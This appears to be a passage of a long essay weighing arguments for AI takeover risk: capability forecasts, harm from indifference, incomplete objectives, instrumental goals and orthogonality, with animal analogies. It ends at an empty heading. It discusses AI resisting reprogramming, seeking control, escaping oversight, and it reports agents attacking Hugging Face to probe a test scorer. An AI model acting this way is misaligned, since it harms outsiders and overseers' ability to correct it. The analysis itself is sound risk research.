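Even if AI could be much cleverer than any person, that might not be enough to overpower humanity. Grace thinks an AI would have to match a whole society. She gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people spent several years building the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, joined the project, and this "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She writes that anyone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

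Much of that workforce built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, so this example is also partly about factories. Grace also mentions an important exception. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to level 9 on some scale of difficulty, and adding more mathematicians of the same ability would not help. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would then surpass all of humanity at that kind of problem, even though it was only slightly better than the best human. It is unclear how often progress depends on a few exceptional people in this way.

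The ability to copy AIs is a more general answer to Grace. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years, the million fast copies would do as much thinking in 11 days. A large enough group of AIs could therefore be a society in its own right, if it could coordinate and get the materials it needed.

Grace accepts that the number of AIs could decide whether they take over the world. She writes that AIs that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't, while AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. The outcome also depends on how much of their mental work the AIs do for their own ends rather than for the people using them. If AI at first did only a tiny fraction of the world's mental work, people would have time to get used to its attempts to gain power and learn to deal with them. They would have much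 less time if companies made millions of copies within months of building a capable system.

Some people build Grace's standard into the definition of superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI developers seem to mean a system better at every mental task than any human, and "likely every human combined". Such a system would outdo a society by definition. But this definition makes it harder to show that anyone can build a superintelligence, because evidence that an AI has surpassed the best individual would no longer be enough.

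People will also have better tools by then. Grace points out that an AI artist could work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps not much faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. Better tools help only if people can keep up with them. Someone using an AI adviser in a negotiation has to read the advice before answering, which makes them slower than an AI negotiating for itself.

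### Forecasting and persuasion

No AI can greatly surpass people at a task they already do almost perfectly. Grace uses the word "headroom" for the room to improve on human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful player never loses. Fork design has little, since most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. Difficult tasks can also have little headroom. AI may never forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. Grace expects more headroom where people are slow or use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. She also expects it in contests, where being even slightly better than an opponent helps.

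Some arithmetic supports Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 prediction that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting. Forecasters often receive a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of

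0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A less skilled forecaster who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would have only a slightly lower penalty, because most of the penalty comes from chance.

However, the real probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. An AI that discovered a decisive fact about the election might correctly raise its estimate from 70% to 95%, but nobody knows how often such facts are available. Small improvements can also add up. Someone who wins 55% of a thousand even bets ends up ahead by about a hundred times the stake on each bet.

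So far the prediction has held up reasonably well. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, a system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants, so it did not greatly outperform the best human teams. AI has improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

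This doesn't refute the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests, because giving to a good cause need not harm the donor. It may be much harder to persuade people to hand over their savings or help a machine escape. But the prediction was part of a wider argument that trained humans are already close to the limit at this kind of task, and a threefold lead over professionals is hard to reconcile with that claim. Persuasion also matters more than most skills for an AI that needs human help.

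### What the tests showed in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length, called the time horizon, was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, around the end of 2028.

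The trend may not continue, though, and researchers will struggle to tell, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR would need harder tasks to measure longer horizons, and people would have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, such as air traffic control, though a company could use an AI that completed half its programming tasks if checking them was easy.

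The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test measures how well AI copes with something new. It puts players into small games without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The second set-up used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory during a game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one shows how much the same model can gain from better tools. Both results also count against Deutsch's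 view that systems trained to meet fixed objectives can't cope with the unexpected, at least in games where someone else has decided what counts as winning.

Research has no such clear way to measure success, and AI did worse at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Carrying out a study seems to have been easier for the agents than producing one that experts would accept. But the study covered only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models.

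In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), economics blogger Noah Smith lists other weaknesses of AI, including a lack of long-term memory and an inability to learn on the fly. He expects companies to fix these because they are putting so much money and computing power into AI. Their spending makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. AI is already far ahead of people in some tasks that consist mainly of thinking and have a clear measure of success. The premise that it can gain a large advantage at almost everything goes well beyond this, although the speed of recent progress makes it hard to dismiss.

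Smith draws a much bigger conclusion, declaring in his subtitle that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands. After his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, he reflected that a tiger would have killed him, and he writes that people will now be "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of their lives. But zoos keep tigers that are far stronger than their keepers, and test scores are very little evidence of how well people could contain an AI. In a typical test, people supply the task, the computer and the electricity, and nobody tries to stop the AI from succeeding. A system could get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 without being able to obtain money, hide from its operators or win allies.

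An AI with low test scores could still be dangerous. It might write poor research papers but be very good at breaking into computers, and a single strong ability can be enough to do serious harm. Researchers could learn more about an AI's power by running trials in which it tries to gain money or access and a well-equipped team tries to stop it. But the result would apply only to that AI and that team, and the next model might do much better.

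## Harm from indifference rather than hatred

An AI that could defeat any team trying to stop it would still be harmless if its goals never led it to hurt anyone. The remaining premise is that a superintelligent AI would have goals that give too little weight to human welfare. Researchers who worry about AI mostly expect indifference rather than the hatred that machines usually show in films. Indifference means giving another's welfare no weight, or almost none, when choosing how to act. People treat many animals this way, and the resulting harm is a guide to how much damage is possible without hatred.

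### Four kinds of harm

When engineers build a dam and the rising water floods an anthill, the ants die as a side effect. The engineers may not even know the ants are there. A factory farmer harms hens by using them, since crowded sheds make eggs cheaper to produce. A government removes an obstacle when it pays hunters to shoot wolves because the wolves kill sheep. A boy who pulls the legs off a spider for fun acts out of malice, because he wants the harm itself.

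One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would change for the people involved if the animals vanished overnight.

| Kind of harm | Example | If the animals vanished overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Flooded anthill | The engineers wouldn't notice |
| Use | Factory farm | The farmer would lose his business |
| Removing an obstacle | Wolf cull | The sheep farmers would be pleased |
| Malice | Cruelty to a spider | The boy would have to find another victim |

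The ants would have been safe in another valley, and the wolves might be safe if they left sheep alone. The hens can't make themselves safe by moving or behaving differently, because the farmer wants the hens themselves. But he has a reason to keep plenty of them alive, while the engineers have no such reason with the ants.

Indifference describes the dam well but the farm only partly. The farmer closely monitors the hens' weight, feed and diseases, and he protects them from foxes. He may care about their welfare only where it affects his income, but he cares a great deal whether they exist. Their suffering is a side effect, since he would be just as happy with eggs from hens that felt nothing. The wolf cull may also involve more than indifference. Some of the hunters may hate wolves, while the officials who ordered the cull may have given the wolves' welfare some weight and decided that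 the sheep mattered more.

### Why species are disappearing

People do most of their damage to wild species while producing food and materials. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, compared five causes: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation such as fishing and hunting, pollution, climate change, and invasive species. Because researchers study some causes, especially climate change, more than others, the team used only studies that compared the effects of at least two causes, rather than counting how many studies blamed each one. They screened 45,162 studies, read 575 in full and took data from 163. They then compared the causes in pairs and ranked them by the results.

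Changes in land and sea use ranked first and direct exploitation second, but the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. Pollution was third. Both leading causes were clearly ahead of climate change and invasive species. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. The ranking is an average, and nearly 30% of the paired comparisons went against it. It also reflects what researchers have studied, with much more evidence on vertebrates than on plants or insects, relatively little from Africa, and hardly anything on damage before 1970.

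Jaureguiberry and colleagues explain that land-use change is mainly the spread and intensification of farming, while exploitation is mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. *LIFE*, a paper on mapping extinction risk, cites Red List figures that list farming as a threat to 70% of land vertebrate species and logging as a threat to 46%. Many species face both threats.

These causes don't correspond neatly to motives. A tuna is killed for use, because somebody wants to eat it, but a dolphin that drowns in the same net dies as a side effect. A rancher who clears a forest is using the land and his cattle, and the forest's birds die as a side effect. If he then shoots a jaguar that has been taking calves, he is removing an obstacle. "Indifference" is a fair description of the rancher's attitude to the birds, but a poor description of a fishing crew's attitude to the tuna it tracks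 across an ocean.

The five causes don't include malice, but that alone doesn't show malice is rare, because the researchers chose the categories in advance and based them on what people do rather than why. Still, most wild animals disappear from a ploughed field whether or not the farmer wants to harm them.

### Ants and atoms

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, applied the same idea to machines in a 2016 talk. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, quotes him as saying that people don't hate ants, but when ants seriously get in the way of a human goal, "we annihilate them without a qualm". In the transcript on digitalcast.jp, he gives constructing a building as an example of such a goal, and adds that people sometimes take care to step over ants on the pavement. He feared that people would build machines so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our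 own could destroy us".

That last claim is too strong as it stands. Human goals have almost nothing in common with those of ants, yet ants are still everywhere after thousands of years of human building, and construction never reaches most colonies. How badly ants fare depends on how much of their surroundings people want. A machine whose goals required only enough land for one office block would be a local nuisance. It would threaten everyone only if its goals required far more.

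In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, using molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but people are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". Such a rearrangement would kill everyone unless the AI specifically took existing things, such as people, into account.

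The line about atoms is not very convincing if taken literally. All human bodies together contain about as much chemical energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in half a minute, and the elements in them are common in air, rock and seawater. Builders don't kill ants for the materials in their bodies either. An AI would have much more to gain from the land, water and power supplies that people need to stay alive.

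Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, puts more weight on this kind of harm. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he says that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For example, an AI that surrounded the sun with equipment to collect its energy would leave the Earth to freeze. Soares also thinks an indifferent AI would use living things as fuel if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. He argues that even if asteroids were simpler to mine, the AI could take the Earth as well.

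Another reason he gives is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second with different goals, which might be a serious competitor to the first. Killing everyone might be easier for the first AI than protecting everything it owned against whatever people built next.

An AI could freeze the Earth as a side effect of capturing the sun's energy, burn living things for fuel, or kill people who might build a rival. None of these requires malice. The worry about rivals is the most plausible in the near term, because it doesn't depend on engineering on the scale of the sun. But it is a better argument for disempowerment than for extinction. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, which come from a few factories, so an AI that controlled those factories could prevent a rival without killing anyone. The arguments about energy do lead to extinction, but only if the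 AI wants almost unlimited energy and gives people no weight. Even a little care for people, or a reason to trade with them, might change the outcome.

### What the objective leaves out

Giving an AI a goal that people find useful may not be enough to avoid the problem, as Russell (2014) explains in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food.

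The omitted variables go to extremes because the things people value often compete for the same resources. Suppose a town has 100 units of water a day to divide between its farms and its river. The town needs both, and its welfare is the farms' share multiplied by the river's. The engineers tell a computer system to send the farms as much water as possible but forget to mention the river.

| Water for farms | Water for the river | The town's welfare |
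|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the town starts with 10 units for the farms, a weak system that raises this to 50 makes everyone much better off. The engineers would probably conclude that the objective was a good one and pay for a more capable system. Given the same instruction, that system would dry up the river. An incomplete objective can therefore produce good results for some time before it becomes dangerous.

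In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world, resources are limited, and the machine's objective includes only some of those features. They work out the conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. They also show that the person can do better if the objective refers to the complete state of the world, or if the person can revise it over time, as the town could by telling the system to stop at 50.

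This result is about an idealized optimizer, and real AI systems may pursue their objectives less single-mindedly. Even an idealized optimizer endangers things its objective leaves out only if changing them helps achieve that objective. Interfering with the music in the town's bars, for example, would not help the water system meet its objective.

A limited target looks safer than an instruction to get as much of something as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an online essay, tests this idea with an AI that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as it can, it gains enormously by taking over the world and turning everything into widgets. If its goal is to make exactly 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything but run the factory. But machines break down and deliveries arrive late, so output varies. Suppose the AI's penalty is the square of the difference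 between its output and 15. Its average penalty is then

variance of output + (average output − 15)².

The AI can achieve the second part by running the factory properly. To reduce the variance, it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere.

This gives the AI a reason to want more control, though the reason may be too weak to act on. Suppose ordinary management produces 15 widgets on average with a variance of 4, so the average penalty is 4. Seizing the suppliers would bring the penalty close to zero if it worked. If it failed, people would switch the AI off, output would be zero and the penalty would be 15², or 225. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 4/225, or 1.8%. An AI that wanted as many widgets as possible would accept far worse odds. A limited target therefore protects against an AI of moderate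 ability, but less so against one capable enough to be almost certain of success.

### Instrumental goals and the wish to dominate

The widget maker would seek control over its suppliers only because this helped it hit its target, so the control is an instrumental goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed a general theory of such goals, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) summarizes. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same instrumental ones. An AI looking for cancer drugs and an AI making paperclips would both do better if they stayed in operation, improved their own abilities, and had more money and computers.

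They would also have a reason to preserve their final goals. If people proposed to reprogram the paperclip AI to make stamps, it would judge the proposal by its current goal and expect fewer paperclips. A mother would similarly refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children, even if she knew she would be happy afterwards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people revise an AI's objective over time, but a capable AI might not let them.

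*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that the rule has exceptions, because in some environments an AI would do better by changing its own goal. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who really came to prefer crashing to swerving would have the same advantage as one who had thrown away the steering wheel.

Instrumental goals also matter much less in short tasks. An AI with one minute to translate a letter gains nothing from a plan that would make it rich in a year. The theory is most worrying for AIs that pursue large goals over a long time, and Ngo was least confident that people would build such AIs.

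Some well-known scientists think the idea of AI takeover confuses intelligence with ambition. Pinker, whom Russell quotes, complains that stories of takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, sees no reason for AIs to have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation unless people build these in. This objection has some merit. Humans descend from animals that competed for food, mates and rank, because those that didn't compete left fewer descendants. But a chess program can beat every living player without any desire for status.

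Russell replies, as he does to the off-switch proposal, that nobody needs to build in such wishes, because they will appear as steps towards whatever objective people do build in. The reply works against Pinker and LeCun as long as the machine makes plans and understands that people might switch it off. Russell goes too far when he says it applies to any objective, since an AI asked to translate one letter would have little use for power. The origin of the desire for power also makes a practical difference. A tyrant who enjoys ruling will want to rule even when it gains him nothing else, whereas an AI that wanted power only as a means would lose interest if it had an easier way to reach its goal or if grabbing power was too likely to fail.

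An incident in July 2026 supports Russell's claim that a machine can harm outsiders in pursuit of an objective without any hostility towards them or any love of power. During a test, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AIs would seek lasting power over people, because passing a test is a narrow, short-term aim. The evidence about the agents' motive is also limited, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked records of some of the agents' activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

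### Whether intelligence brings better goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. This challenges the more hopeful objection that a truly intelligent machine would necessarily see that some goals are foolish or wrong and give them up. Russell traces the idea behind the thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and says that engineers take it for granted. Their methods for training an AI by reward work the same way whatever they reward.

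The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees. He thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell accepts that the machine may well understand this, but points out that it won't treat the trouble as a problem if its objective doesn't include what people are losing. Human behaviour towards animals is good evidence that understanding a harm doesn't guarantee caring about it. People built factory farms even though they understand the suffering of hens far better than foxes do.

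The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a subtler objection in 2021, which Häggström (2021) describes and tries to answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon reduce the case for AI risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to reason about how to achieve a goal one already has. An AI with general intelligence might reconsider a terrible goal, while an AI with only instrumental intelligence might never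 escape human control. If so, the argument doesn't show that any single machine would be both uncontrollable and indifferent.

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This seems right about control, because to escape it an AI would have to predict what people will do, find weaknesses in computer systems and plan several steps ahead, all of which is reasoning about how to reach a goal. It could even study moral philosophy if this helped it to predict people or win them over. The argument from animals to machines also uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense throughout, so it doesn't switch between two meanings.

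Müller and Cannon still have a point about what an intelligent machine might do in practice. Humans are the only beings known to have general intelligence at this level, and they sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, as when they give up their religion or stop eating meat. But someone who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse usually had some sympathy for animals already, and the visit made it harder to ignore. An AI with a mixture of values might revise them similarly, but the result would depend on whether those values already included concern for people.

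*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the orthogonality thesis from another direction. It calls stories of an AI turning the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two developed together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs "to survive and flourish". This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a mind could have any goal. Bostrom's thesis covers only what is possible "in principle", so it can't show that a paperclip maximizer is at all likely.

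An AI could be indifferent to people without having a bizarre goal. Tigers evolved values that suit tigers, and these include no concern for deer. If intelligence always comes with values, a machine could be just as indifferent to people, because its values would depend on what had helped it succeed during its development. Those values might include concern for people if developers had rewarded the machine in the right way, but the link between intelligence and values doesn't guarantee this.

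## Why humans spare or protect some species

People care to some degree about other species. They vaccinate dogs, campaign against cages for hens and send vets into the forest to treat gorillas. A superintelligent AI might likewise care about people a little, or have some use for them. How humans treat the animals they value gives some idea of how much this would help people. A valued species can still survive only in tiny numbers, or in large numbers but poor conditions, and even animals that live well may have no say in what happens to them.

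### Gorillas, dogs, chickens and horses

Mountain gorillas are the most encouraging case. They live in two forests, one on the Virunga volcanoes, on the border of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the other around Bwindi in Uganda. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* gives estimates of 260 to 290 gorillas in the Virungas in the early 1970s and 639 to 669 in 2015 and 2016. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,063 from censuses in 2015 and 2018, and quotes an official who says that preliminary data from a new census show further growth.

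The mountain gorillas' recovery took more than ordinary protection. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* compares two sets of gorillas between 1967 and 2008. Those unused to people had intensive conventional protection, such as law enforcement, and their numbers fell by 0.7% a year. Habituated gorillas, which had learned to tolerate people, also had a separate team guarding each group throughout the day and vets who treated snare wounds and respiratory disease. Their numbers grew by 4.1% a year, fast enough to double in about 17 years. Some of the difference may come from where the groups lived, since the vegetation varies across the volcanoes. Still, it seems unlikely that the gorillas would have recovered if people had merely tried not to harm them.

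Protection on this scale means paying staff to follow every habituated group every day, indefinitely. Tourists help pay for it. Rwanda doubled the price of an hour with the gorillas to $1,500 in 2017, and Xinhua reports that communities near Uganda's gorillas receive a share of tourist revenue. Even so, Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Grauer's gorillas, close relatives in eastern Congo, have declined by about 60% in roughly twenty years. People presumably have nothing against them, but armed conflict, mining and farming have made them much harder to protect.

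Mountain gorillas can also grow in number without becoming happier. They need more land, but people have decided how much they get. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* notes that the forests can hardly expand because so many people live around them. In some areas, encounters between gorilla groups have become up to six times as frequent, according to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*, and these encounters can kill adult males and infants.

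Dogs vastly outnumber wolves, which number only a few hundred thousand. Many dogs are cherished pets, while others scavenge in streets and rubbish dumps. Human affection doesn't always make their lives better. People have bred pugs and bulldogs to have very short faces, largely because owners like the look, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe as a result.

Chickens are numerous, but people feel little affection for them. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, and people kill over 70 billion a year for meat. A typical meat chicken lives about six weeks. Hatcheries that supply egg farms kill billions of male chicks soon after they hatch, because the chicks will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

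Horses lost most of their usefulness within a lifetime as tractors, lorries and cars took over their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers sent many to slaughter and bred far fewer. Horse numbers later recovered to several million because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

| Animal | Survival | Numbers | Welfare | Say in its future |
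|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | Depends on constant protection | About 1,000 | Mostly free, with some medical care, but crowded in places | None |
| Dog | Secure | About a billion | From excellent to miserable | Can beg or refuse to walk |
| Chicken | Secure while people eat it | Over 20 billion | Mostly very poor | None |
| Horse | Secure | Fell by almost 90% in the United States | Varies, but many no longer do heavy work | Can resist its rider |

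An AI that kept billions of humans for some purpose could therefore be much worse for them than one that kept a few thousand out of affection. People living under a more powerful being would want security, large numbers, good lives and real influence over what happens to them, and none of these animals has all four.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do useful work that people can't force them to do, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, driving pests off crops and looking for leaks inside walls. She is answering a common objection to the suggestion that AI might trade with people instead of killing them. The objection is that people don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing people want that people couldn't simply take. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which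 would cost around $3 in sugar. The colony could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, much less than a human cleaner would charge.

In her view, the real obstacle is communication, because people can't tell ants what they want, and ants may not have the concepts or memory to keep a bargain. If ants could understand even one offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle. It could at least warn them to get out of the way, though the warning would help only if they had somewhere to go.

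Grace admits that people might eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do many things that people can't. But she points out that AI may become very powerful well before it can do everything people do.

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade, the law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia's advantage is greatest in buns, so it makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia then needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

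The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will continue to exist no matter what, and Yudkowsky thinks this assumption is why it fails as a reassurance about AI. Workers need food and space, and keeping them is not always profitable. Suppose a person's work is worth $50 a day to an AI, and the AI could earn $20 a day from the land and energy that the person needs. The AI gains $30 a day by keeping the person. If better machines let the AI earn $60 a day from the same land and energy, it loses $10 a day by keeping the person, even though the person works as well as before.

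Tractors gave American farmers a reason to stop keeping horses. In the early twentieth century, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. A farmer who bought a tractor could replace the horse's work and also sell the crops it would have eaten.

People have an advantage over horses because they own property. An AI that respected property rights would have to buy or rent the land it wanted, and the owners could live on the money even if nobody needed their work. But owning property protects people only as long as someone enforces their rights. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans in the Americas sometimes gained at least as much by taking the inhabitants' land as by trading with them. Trade could keep people safe while AI still needed them, perhaps for a long time, but it is a poor reason to expect them to be safe after that.

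### A little kindness

Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks AI might spare people for a similar reason. In an online exchange with Soares, he argued that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to satisfying those wants. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would not devote even a trillionth of its resources to the wants of weaker creatures. If an AI controlled the solar system or more, that share might be enough to give everyone alive a decent life.

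Christiano gives several reasons to expect some kindness from AI. A mind with many different preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them. Developers also train AI to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to behave helpfully, whereas evolution did not select humans for kindness to cows. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because even an AI that cared a little about them might kill them in a conflict or through rapid industrialization.

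Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and most would not give people a future they wanted. An AI might grant people's wishes, but only the most careful people would wish for something that left them alive and well. Or it might want to improve people first. Soares thinks humans who met a young alien civilization would rather teach it about friendship than give it whatever it asked for. Pug breeding supports his point, since breeders are fond of pugs but prefer a version that has trouble breathing.

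The online essay *Are We Their Chimps?* suggests that a superintelligent AI would identify with humans as its forerunners, much as people identify with chimpanzees, and would therefore protect them. A commenter answers that people care far more about many other things, and would happily give up some of the chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom for those things. Chimpanzees' resemblance to humans has even given people a reason to harm them. Researchers infected chimpanzees with hepatitis because their bodies respond to the virus much as human bodies do.

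Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI takeover would certainly kill everyone. But its evidence comes from a single intelligent species, humans, whose kindness varies widely from one animal to another. It also leaves open whether a small amount of care would change what an AI did.

### Sunlight and land

Yudkowsky's essay replies to people who hope that AI will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, which is about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's total output. Yudkowsky puts the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion, and the same share of that would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. An AI with no interest in people would likewise have no reason to accept even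 a tiny loss for them.

Christiano's AI does have some interest in people, so their fate depends on how much it would give up for them. A millionth of the sun's output is more than 2,000 times what the Earth receives, so an AI willing to give up that much could leave the Earth's sunlight alone. A trillionth is only about 0.2% of the Earth's sunlight. That is nearly 20 times as much energy as people use now, and might keep everyone alive in heated buildings with artificial light, but the forests would die and the oceans would freeze.

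An AI that cares slightly might also decide to leave people nothing at all, depending on how much it values having more for itself. Suppose it has 100 units of land. It takes *x* units and leaves 100 − *x* as habitat for people, and it gives that habitat a weight *w* compared with its own use of the land. If each extra unit is worth as much as the last, it chooses *x* to maximize

*x* + *w*(100 − *x*).

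With *w* = 0.01, the AI gains 1 and loses 0.01 for each unit it takes, no matter how many it has already taken, so it takes everything. It would do the same for any *w* below 1, even if it cared about human habitat 99% as much as about its own.

Now suppose that land matters less to each side the more of it that side already has. Logarithms are a common way to represent this, and the AI now maximizes

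ln *x* + *w* ln(100 − *x*).

It stops taking land when the gain from another unit equals the loss, which happens when 1/*x* = *w*/(100 − *x*). It therefore leaves 100*w*/(1 + *w*) units, or about one unit when *w* = 0.01.

| Weight on human habitat (*w*) | Land left if value is linear | Land left if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

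The two AIs in each row give human habitat the same weight. The logarithmic one spares some of it because its hundredth unit of land would add very little, while losing the last unit of habitat would be a disaster for people. An AI that cares only slightly about people can therefore protect them if it values each extra unit of land less than the one before, but not if it values every unit equally.

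In a mixed case, the AI values each extra unit for itself equally, but it recognizes that people's last bit of land matters most to them. It then maximizes *x* + *w* ln(100 − *x*) and leaves people exactly *w* units, or 0.01. It would leave the same 0.01 units if it had a million units to divide instead of a hundred, so people would get no more in a larger solar system.

A species left with a little land may still not survive. Under the logarithm, any amount of habitat is much better than none, but a gorilla population needs enough forest to feed itself and avoid inbreeding. Likewise, if people needed two units to survive, one unit would be as useless to them as zero.

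Humans seem closer to the logarithmic case, since about 17% of the world's land lies in protected areas. But governments tend to put parks on steep, high or remote land that farmers have little use for, so people have given up less than the figure suggests. How an AI's wants would behave is an open question. Yudkowsky expects that at least one of an AI's many goals would always benefit from more energy, so it would want all the sun's output. His argument is plausible for an AI with many unbounded goals, but he doesn't show that developers will inevitably build one.

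### Whether species usually settle down together

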